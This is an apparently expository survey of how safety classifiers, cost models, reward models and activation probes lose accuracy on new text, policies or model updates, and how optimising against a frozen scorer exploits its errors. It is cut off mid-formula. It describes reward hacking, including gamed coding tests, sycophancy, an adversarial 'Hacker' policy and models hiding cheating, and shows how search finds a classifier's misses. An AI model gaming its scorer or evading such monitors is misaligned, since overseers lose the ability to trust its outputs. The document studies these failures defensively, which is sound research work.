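A safety classifier can judge finished text without information about who wrote it, as long as the content rules are about the text itself. But a classifier that reads an answer while it is being written, such as Anthropic's output classifier, has to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. A chemistry lesson and a recipe for a weapon can begin the same way, so the right estimate partway through depends on how the chatbot is likely to continue, just as the risk beside the ledge depends on the robot's policy. Assuming the safest continuation doesn't help, because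 a chatbot can always stop writing. The lowest achievable harm is then the harm already in the text, and a filter based on it could never stop an answer before the harmful part.

Cost models also score finished responses, so the ledge problem mostly doesn't arise for ordinary chat, but it does when the response is an action, such as deleting a file, whose harm depends on what the system does next. Before training a new policy against an old cost model, a developer can sample several responses to each prompt and check how much the costs vary. If the costs hardly vary, people should read some of the responses, since the policy may be harmless or the cost model may be failing to detect harm.

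Cost critics are the hardest to reuse. A critic trained on one policy's behaviour needs at least checking, and probably retraining, when a new policy behaves differently. A critic that estimates the lowest achievable risk can stay frozen for longer, but it needs a reliable backup controller or some record of the risk already taken.

A missing signal from a harm head is easy to overlook. Suppose a reward model gives helpfulness and safety a weight of 0.5 each. For some new policy, the helpfulness scores have a variance of 0.25 and the safety scores are all the same. The combined score then has a variance of 0.5² × 0.25, or about 0.06, all from helpfulness. Training would go ahead and the combined score would rise, although the safety head had no influence on the policy. A developer would notice this only by looking at the safety scores separately.

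## How accuracy changes when outputs come from a new source

A harm model can lose accuracy on a new policy's outputs even if nobody has trained that policy against it. A high benchmark score doesn't rule this out, because the score is an average over one mix of examples.

Suppose the forum classifier catches 95% of openly abusive answers but only 30% of politely contemptuous ones. In its test set, 90% of the abusive answers are open and 10% are polite, so it catches 85.5% + 3% = 88.5% of them. If a new chatbot's abusive answers are 20% open and 80% polite, the classifier catches only 19% + 24% = 43% of them, even though it still catches the same share of each kind.

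The mix of text a harm model judges can change because users send different prompts or because a different policy writes the responses. A change in the content rules changes which verdicts are correct but leaves the text the same. If the harm model is a probe, which reads a policy's activations, updating the policy can change the probe's input even when the text stays the same. Many published tests change several of these things at once, so it is often unclear which one lowered accuracy.

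### Similar averages, different guards

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 12 existing guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard, on datasets that they had not used to train it. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | ToxicChat (prompts) | OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | BeaverTails (responses) | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 | 79.1 | 67.8 | 78.1 |
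| NemoGuard 8B | 76.8 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.9 | 68.5 | 86.6 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.6 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 77.6 | 75.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |

NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard are half a point apart on average. But NemoGuard is 8 points ahead on ToxicChat and 9 points behind on BeaverTails, so the better choice depends on the kind of text being screened. The researchers have a stake in the comparison because they built one of the guards, and one researcher works at IBM Research, whose parent company makes Granite Guardian, another guard in the test.

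Some of the spread comes from how common harm is in each dataset. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of about 92 if half the prompts are harmful. If 7% are harmful, roughly the share in ToxicChat, its F1 is about 70, because false alarms make up a large part of its flags. A low score on a new dataset therefore doesn't prove that the text is harder to judge.

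Accuracy on a new source also depends on the threshold for flagging a response as harmful. On a dataset of responses from the Safe RLHF project, the smallest ShieldGemma guard had an F1 of only 26 out of 100 at the standard threshold of 0.5, yet it scored 91 on a measure that averages over all thresholds. It ranked the responses well but gave most of the harmful ones a score below 0.5. A developer with some labelled examples from the new source could fix much of this by lowering the threshold.

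Artificial Analysis describes its guard comparison as independent, though it ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. The comparison used 7,232 prompts from three public datasets released in 2023 and 2024. Each dataset counts for a third of the average, so 450 prompts from one have the same weight as 5,083 from another. The guards judged only prompts, so the results don't show whether a guard's accuracy depends on which policy wrote a response.

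### New prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten guards 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research. These are the results for five of the guards:

| Guard | Accuracy on published prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop in points |
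|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error on the new scores is about 8 points either way. Qwen3Guard's drop is far too large to be due to chance, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's could be.

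The two sets also contain different numbers of harmless prompts, about 500 in the published set and only 10 in the new one. If each guard is equally accurate on harmless prompts from either set, Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of the harmful published prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about 50% and 49%, so most of its small drop in accuracy comes from the change in the share of harmless prompts.

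Young argues that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at this. But a small drop in accuracy between the two prompt sets doesn't show that a guard is accurate, since one that guessed at random would have no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, and in 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

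The large drops have several possible causes. The published prompts may have been in the guards' training data, which would inflate the first column, but Young says this can't be proved. The guards may instead have learned the style of public test prompts. Young also wrote the new prompts with an idea of what would get past a guard, so they probably overstate the loss on ordinary traffic. Some of the errors may be disagreements about the rules. For example, one of the new prompts that Young prints asks what protects against social engineering, a question many content rules would allow. The experiment nearly isolates the effect of changing the prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the loss would appear with a random sample of new users.

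### Words and context

A guard may do badly on new text because it has learned to react to words that often accompany harm. Lek and colleagues tested this with harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 correctly passed 95% of them, WildGuard 77% and the smallest Granite guard only 28%. In another example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt reversed some guards' verdicts.

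*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes a similar criticism of Dai and colleagues' cost model. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the response says to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this response 0.80, on the harmful side. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The paper's own cost model, trained only on harmful-or-harmless labels, rated both responses safe.

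The paper also compared the two cost models on responses to 1,000 prompts. Of the responses written by a Safe RLHF policy, the older model classified 94 as safe and the newer one 786. Human experts agreed with about 91% of each model's "safe" classifications. They confirmed that 714 of the newer model's 786 were safe, so the older model flagged at least 628 safe responses as harmful.

These numbers show that the older model flagged far too much, but not that particular words were the reason. Its zero point could have been in the wrong place instead. The paper suggests how this might happen. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five harmful-or-harmless labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe response that people found slightly worse than the others can end up with a cost above zero. A developer could correct a misplaced zero by moving the cut-off, whereas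 a model that reacts to particular words needs better training data.

A second test, using XSTest's 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, doesn't settle this either. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, the older model scored 0.07 out of 1, while the newer one scored 0.91 and human judges scored 0.89. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The older model's low score suggests that it called nearly everything harmful, including proper refusals.

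This result is strange because Dai and colleagues trained their final policy to keep its average cost below −3, and their cost models identified harmful responses with at least 84% accuracy in every round. The new prompts may have been much harder, or the comparison may not have reproduced the original set-up. The prompts and the labelling standard both changed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either one caused the loss. The experiment also comes from the developers of the rival cost model.

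### New content rules

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) isolates a change of rules much better. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a copy in which an image editor has changed only the unsafe part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every image under five sets of content rules. Set 1 allows everything, while set 5 forbids even innocent physical contact and makes 59% of the images unsafe. Because the images are the same under every set, any difference in the correct verdict must come from the rules.

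The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model that reads images and text on one set of rules at a time, then tested it on all five. The model received the relevant rules in writing each time. The scores are accuracy for set 1, which has no unsafe images, and F1 for the others:

| Fine-tuned on | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
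| Set 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Set 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The zeros are unsurprising because every label under set 1 is "safe", so the model learned to call everything safe whatever the written rules said. Training on set 5 raised the score on set 5 by 14 points but changed the other scores by only −7 to +4. Training on set 4 raised the score on set 4 by 3 points and lowered the score on the stricter set 5 by 12. Flagging every image would score about 74 on set 5, which is better than the model did after training on set 4.

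With so few images, a difference of two or three points may reflect only a handful of verdicts. Even so, giving the new rules in writing to a guard trained on only one set was clearly not enough. The training method also mattered. Reinforcement learning on set 4 raised scores by about 4 points on set 4 and about 3 points on set 5. Jiang and colleagues' text guard, which trained on many variants of its rules, performed better on unseen ones.

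### A frozen probe on an updated model

Updating a model can reduce the accuracy of both probes and classifiers that read its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a text. Researchers usually measure this loss with *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

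In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of small Qwen models, froze it, and then altered the embeddings. A change of size 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about one degree, cut ROC-AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. A company that monitored only confidence might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working.

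The researchers changed the embeddings artificially, by adding random noise, moving them all in one direction or rotating them. They did not update a model, and they warn that real updates may behave differently.

The change may also be much larger than it sounds. Random noise of size 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, so adding it to an embedding of length 1 would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports that moving every embedding in the same direction destroys the ranking, which is hard to explain because this should change all the scores by nearly the same amount.

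Results on real updates are more mixed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then tested the frozen probes on updated versions of those models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered ROC-AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, ROC-AUC fell by at least this much in 36% of cases for probes that detect harmful prompts and 57% for probes that detect private information.

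New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. The models still represented the information, but in a different direction from the one the old probe used. Duan could often correct this without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and learning a map between their activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in one set of tests, although a case only had to regain half of its lost ROC-AUC or get back above 0.70 to count as repaired.

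A filter can also fail while its ROC-AUC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the highest 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking doesn't change, but the filter now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds frozen across 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

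This kind of failure takes little work to fix. The developer can use the updated model to score the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, then choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons in the study's first phase, this returned the false-alarm rate to its target without new labels. Both these experiments and Duan's isolate the change in representation well, because they changed only the network and kept the same prompts and labels.

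### A different policy

The dispute over reuse is mainly about what happens when a different policy writes the responses. A controlled test would have several policies answer the same prompts, have people label the answers under the same rules, and measure the harm model's accuracy separately for each policy. None of these studies does that, but Lek and colleagues cite earlier work in which guards became overconfident when a different model wrote the responses.

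In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had eight language models respond to 977 prompts and compared how reward models for general quality ranked the responses. Each reward model tended to rank responses from its own *base model*, the language model it was built from, slightly higher than other reward models did. The tendency remained among reward models trained on the same data. Differences in the text can't explain it, because all the reward models ranked the same responses. If harm heads have the same tendency, they may be a little too lenient towards policies from their own family.

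RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can find the correct response among four. Scores on it were a good predictor of how well reward models chose among a policy's samples. Malik and colleagues had a policy called Tulu write 16 answers to each question in a range of tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

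They then used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Three of these were deliberately poor. The results for the other 14 were as follows:

| Reward model | Number | Benchmark score | Result when choosing among 16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
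| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the best benchmark scores and made the best choices among samples, but training with them barely improved the policy. Yet Tulu and Llama Instruct were both developed from the same original Llama model.

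Some runs isolate the effect of the base model. With the same training data, learning rate and number of passes, a reward model built on Tulu led to a score of 60.4, while two built on Llama Instruct led to 54.5 and 55.8. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of reusing the finished reward model. This fits Razin and colleagues' theorem that the best reward model can depend on the policy.

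The Llama-based reward models did better than all the other reward models at choosing among 16 of Tulu's own answers, so they don't seem to have misjudged Tulu's original outputs. Their weakness appeared only when training used their scores to change the policy.

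## What optimisation against a fixed harm model does

A harm model that is usually right can still let through a lot of harm if a system searches for its mistakes. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's responses to some kind of prompt are harmful, and a frozen classifier misses 5% of those. Then 0.5% of all responses are missed harms. The system writes several responses, discards any that the classifier flags, and delivers the one with the highest reward. If the reward ranks missed harms above everything else, the system delivers one whenever at least one is available. With n responses, the chance of that is 1 − 0.995ⁿ:

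| Responses to choose from | Chance that at least one is a missed harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but the reward matters as much as the number of responses. If the reward is unrelated to harm, the system delivers a missed harm only about 0.5% of the time, however many responses it can choose from. Real objectives usually fall in between. A helpfulness reward can favour missed harms on dangerous prompts, because a thorough answer to a dangerous question may well count as helpful.

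The formula also assumes that every response has the same chance of being a missed harm, independently of the others. Suppose all the misses come from one prompt in ten, and 5% of the responses to those prompts are missed harms. The chance of at least one missed harm in 100 responses is then over 99% on those prompts and zero on the rest, so the average is about 10% instead of 39%. This lower average is better for the typical user, but an attacker who knows which prompts work will succeed almost every time.

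Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely each time they appear, so it does not depend on drawing a lucky sample. In practice, a developer needs to know how far they can optimise a policy against a fixed score before the true quality starts to fall.

### How far a policy can go before quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. As in the renewal experiments, a large reward model, here with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses in place of people. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels. They then optimised a policy against a frozen proxy and tracked both models' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

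Simple formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score was

- d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n samples
- d(α − β log d) in reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α measures how much the early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy's errors undo the benefit. Setting the slope to zero shows where each curve peaks: at d = α/2β for the best of n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

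For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gains the most at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. The KL divergence of this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about 148 samples. At d = 4 the gain is zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was at the start.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

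Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. More labels helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than choosing among samples, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A developer therefore can't take a KL limit that is safe for choosing among samples and apply it to reinforcement learning, even with the same harm model and policy.

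Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is encouraging for reuse, because a KL limit found on a small policy might also work for a larger one. But they tested only two sizes, and both policies came from the GPT-3 family and had the same kind of initial training, so the comparison is weak evidence about policies from other developers.

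Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The smallest of their three policies, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was much less prone to it. In these methods the policy also does the job of the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger scorer. Although the difference seems at first to contradict the result above, it fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger scorers hold up better.

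The 2022 curves describe general quality as judged by another model, not harm as judged by people. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer strategically, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could. Today's policies are far more capable, and the OpenAI reasoning models that learned to hide their cheating suggest the warning was reasonable.

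### What more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

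This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in their simplified model the labels carry no information about any others. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) better than a typical one, so no use of the labels can gain more than that. A policy that moves by K can also gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer, so the lower of the two limits applies.

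Once the KL divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of labels, increasing it further brings no more true improvement and risks over-optimisation. The safe KL divergence therefore grows very slowly with the number of labels. Ten times as many labels add only 2.3 to it, and going from 600 labels to 300,000 adds 6.2. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%.

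To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. Formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, a gain proportional to log M fitted about as well as the proposed formula.

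These fits describe the peak's height, while the rule for how far it is safe to optimise comes from the theory. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed one. They too measured general quality, not harm.

Their full formula for the limit, log(pM), includes a term that matters for reuse. The term p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, and they treat it as a rough measure of how well labels from some prompts carry over to others. They don't apply this to reuse, but it extends naturally. Suppose the forum classifier has 300,000 labels. The safe KL divergence would be around 12.6 if all of them were relevant to a new policy, but around 8.0 if only 1% were. The real numbers would differ because the theory gives the safe divergence only roughly. Still, a harm model with a large training set could effectively have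 a much smaller one when it judges something new.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, explain why a low error rate on the starting policy's outputs is not enough. In the ideal case, training with a KL penalty reweights the starting policy as in LARA, here by exp(r / β), where r is the learned score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. This β is a different quantity from the one in Gao and colleagues' curves. The exponential magnifies errors where the score is high. Suppose that the missed harms from the first example, 0.5% of responses, score 5 points higher than everything else. With β = 1, each missed harm becomes about 148 times more likely relative to other responses, and missed harms make up 43% of the trained policy's output. With β = 0.5, they make up 99%, although the scorer's average error on the starting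 policy's outputs is the same in both cases.

Higuchi and colleagues prove their results for a small, idealised network, so the results don't establish a safe value of β for a real harm model. But they find that fewer values of β are safe when a frozen, imperfect scorer weights the examples used to fit a new reward model.

### Lower toxicity scores, judged by people

None of this work measured harm or asked people for their judgement. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did both. Working at DeepMind, they took a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three ways of making its text less toxic:

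- They scored the training documents with Perspective, removed the most toxic ones and trained the model on the rest. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents.
- They had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first one that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, they kept the one with the lowest score.
- They used a method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, guided by a small toxicity classifier that reads those activations.

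For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of about 20 tokens. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective:

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Strictly filtered training data | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Choosing among continuations | 31% | 5% | 1% |
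| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three together | 8% | 1% | 0% |

Welbl and colleagues then used human ratings to check whether the improvement was real. They prepared 300 continuations for each version, deliberately including many with high Perspective scores. At least three of 49 annotators rated each continuation, and the researchers corrected the averages for the extra high-scoring samples.

The average human toxicity rating fell along with the Perspective score, and versions that scored better on Perspective mostly got better ratings from people too. This is evidence for reuse, because a classifier trained on people's comments helped make a language model that human judges rated as less toxic.

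But among the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, the annotators found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the methods became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms.

This disagreement can arise even if the model had not learned to exploit Perspective. Suppose that 80 of every 100 flagged continuations are toxic at first and 20 are harmless. If an intervention removes 95% of the toxic ones and none of the harmless ones, 4 toxic and 20 harmless ones remain, so five out of six flags are now wrong. Perspective is still as accurate on any given sentence as it was before, but its score is no longer a useful target because lowering it further would mostly mean removing harmless text.

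The false alarms were concentrated on certain subjects. After the strictest data filtering, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept pushing the score down would have taught the language model to avoid that subject.

The filtered models had already become worse at modelling text by and about some groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. The unmodified model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors, but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups compared, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, although it was already higher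 on them before filtering.

Perspective's scores were misleading about these groups in another way. When the prompts were tweets, the strictly filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% in White-aligned English. Human annotators found no such gap. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference smaller than the margins of error.

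Even a serious problem may barely change the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's outputs, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −(log ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For a text of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts at least a quarter of outputs, the limit is less than 0.014. A filter that rejected every text about women could therefore leave the average loss nearly unchanged.

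The study tested fairly gentle optimisation. None of the three methods used reinforcement learning, and two relied on classifiers other than Perspective. Harm fell, and the main drawback was lost coverage rather than many missed harms. The researchers didn't train the model directly on Perspective's score for thousands of steps, so the results don't show what that would have done.

### The highest score and the worst policy

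Developers often follow the score during training to see how well it is going. An experiment by Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, shows how little that score can mean. They trained the same chatbot, Alpaca-7B, with each of four reward models of about the same size and otherwise identical settings. Three annotators then compared the results with the preferred responses from a public dataset:

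| Reward model | Accuracy on harmlessness pairs | Chatbot judged better | Tie | Chatbot judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

During training, Beaver gave the highest average reward of the four and Starling the lowest. Beaver produced the worst chatbot and Starling the best.

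Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, as Liu and colleagues point out, so Beaver's scores might have been higher even if its judgements had been excellent. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can't choose between scorers by their scores during training, but not that a higher training score makes a policy worse. Ranking the four scorers by accuracy on a separate, cleaned-up test set gave roughly the right order.

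Beaver may also have been a poor choice for the job. It comes from the Safe RLHF project, which used a separate cost model for harm. If Liu and colleagues used only the project's reward model, that would help explain why it picked the right response in only 29.6% of the safety pairs on a public benchmark. It wouldn't fully explain Beaver's poor results, because Beaver also did much worse than chance on one of the helpfulness tests.

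### KL limits and ensembles

Renewing the harm model is one response to over-optimisation. Other methods keep the scorer fixed and limit what the policy can do with it, or add something that makes it harder to exploit. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several of these with their own method, ARA. One test measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Another measured how often it gamed coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test outputs into its code. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

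| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Coding tasks gamed | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

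The KL penalty removed less than half of the extra sycophancy caused by training, and it lowered helpfulness by about 9 points. This agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they cautioned that this might depend on the settings. A penalty therefore helps only if it stops the policy at the right point, and finding that point requires a measure of true harm separate from the harm model.

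The missed-harm example shows why a KL limit is a blunt tool. To raise the share of missed harms from 0.5% to q, a policy has to move by a KL divergence of at least

q · log(q / 0.005) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.995)

That comes to 0.21 for a share of 10%, 1.96 for 50% and 5.3 for 100%. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples uses about 6. A limit tight enough to prevent a twentyfold increase in missed harms would also prevent most of what developers want from training.

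An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, as Wolf and colleagues did with their old reward models. As with combined filters, it helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose a second classifier also misses 5% of harmful responses and its misses are unrelated to the first one's. Then 0.025% of all responses are harmful and get past both, and the chance of finding one among 500 falls from 92% to about 12%. Searching twenty times as many responses, 10,000, brings the chance back to 92%.

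Beigi and colleagues found that the ensemble reduced sycophancy and gaming only slightly more than the KL penalty did. They attribute the weakness of a related method, which looks for disagreement between reward models, to biases the models share from training on the same data. Shared biases probably limit the ensemble too, as Anthropic's results with pairs of text classifiers also suggest.

### Training an auditor to spot exploits

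ARA keeps the reward model frozen and trains a second model to recognise when a high score is undeserved. It works in two stages.

In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the frozen reward model by any means it can find. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses. Much like a probe, the Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input rather than the text. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so both improve together.

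Not everything the Hacker writes is an exploit, so the researchers select responses that score higher than the one people preferred and whose activations differ from the rejected response's in a different direction than the preferred response's do. These responses score higher for a reason that doesn't match what people liked.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy. Its reward is

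R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ controls how harshly the method treats suspicious responses. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps about 4%.

Those two ratings are the Auditor's averages for 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. Its activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the groups, but its final score did not.

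As the table shows, Beigi and colleagues reduced sycophancy almost to its level before reinforcement learning, with little loss of helpfulness. ARA also beat a reward model retrained once on the Hacker's exploits, which suggests that adding an auditor to a frozen reward model can sometimes work better than retraining it once. Gaming on coding tasks also fell sharply, but at 18.4% it was still almost five times as common as before training.

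It is less clear whether one Auditor could protect a harm model across several objectives. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could also detect padded answers fairly well, and vice versa, with an ROC-AUC of about 0.75 to 0.77. The figure fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above guessing, when code gaming was either the training task or the test task. A Hacker trained only to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%. A policy that learns to exploit a score under one objective may therefore keep doing so under the next.

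None of the tests involved harmful content, and developers would have to adapt ARA to use it with a cost model. This is because the multiplication pulls a suspicious score towards zero, which penalises a response only if scores are positive and higher is better. A suspicious response with a cost of +4 would look less harmful after the correction. ARA also needs access to the scorer's activations, so developers can't use it with moderation tools available only through an API.

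In the second stage, the Auditor is also a fixed learned model. At the settings that worked best, it misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses, depending on the task and the kind of response. Beigi and colleagues argue that training the Auditor against an adversary prepares it for the milder pressure of ordinary training. But the calculation at the start of this section applies to the Auditor as it does to a classifier, and a longer or stronger training run could produce responses that the Auditor misses.

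### A guarantee about the score

A different approach is to test the finished policy and release it only if it passes. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developed a version of Safe RLHF, called HC-RLHF, that comes with a statistical guarantee. (Chittepu also led the work on LARA.)

HC-RLHF first sets some prompts aside. It then trains the policy on the others under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

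average cost + k · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit on the average cost, and k depends on how much data there is and how much confidence the developer wants. The extra term leaves a safety margin so that the policy is likely to pass the final test.

For that test, the policy answers the m prompts that the developer set aside, and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the policy's true average cost:

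upper bound = sample average + t · s / √m

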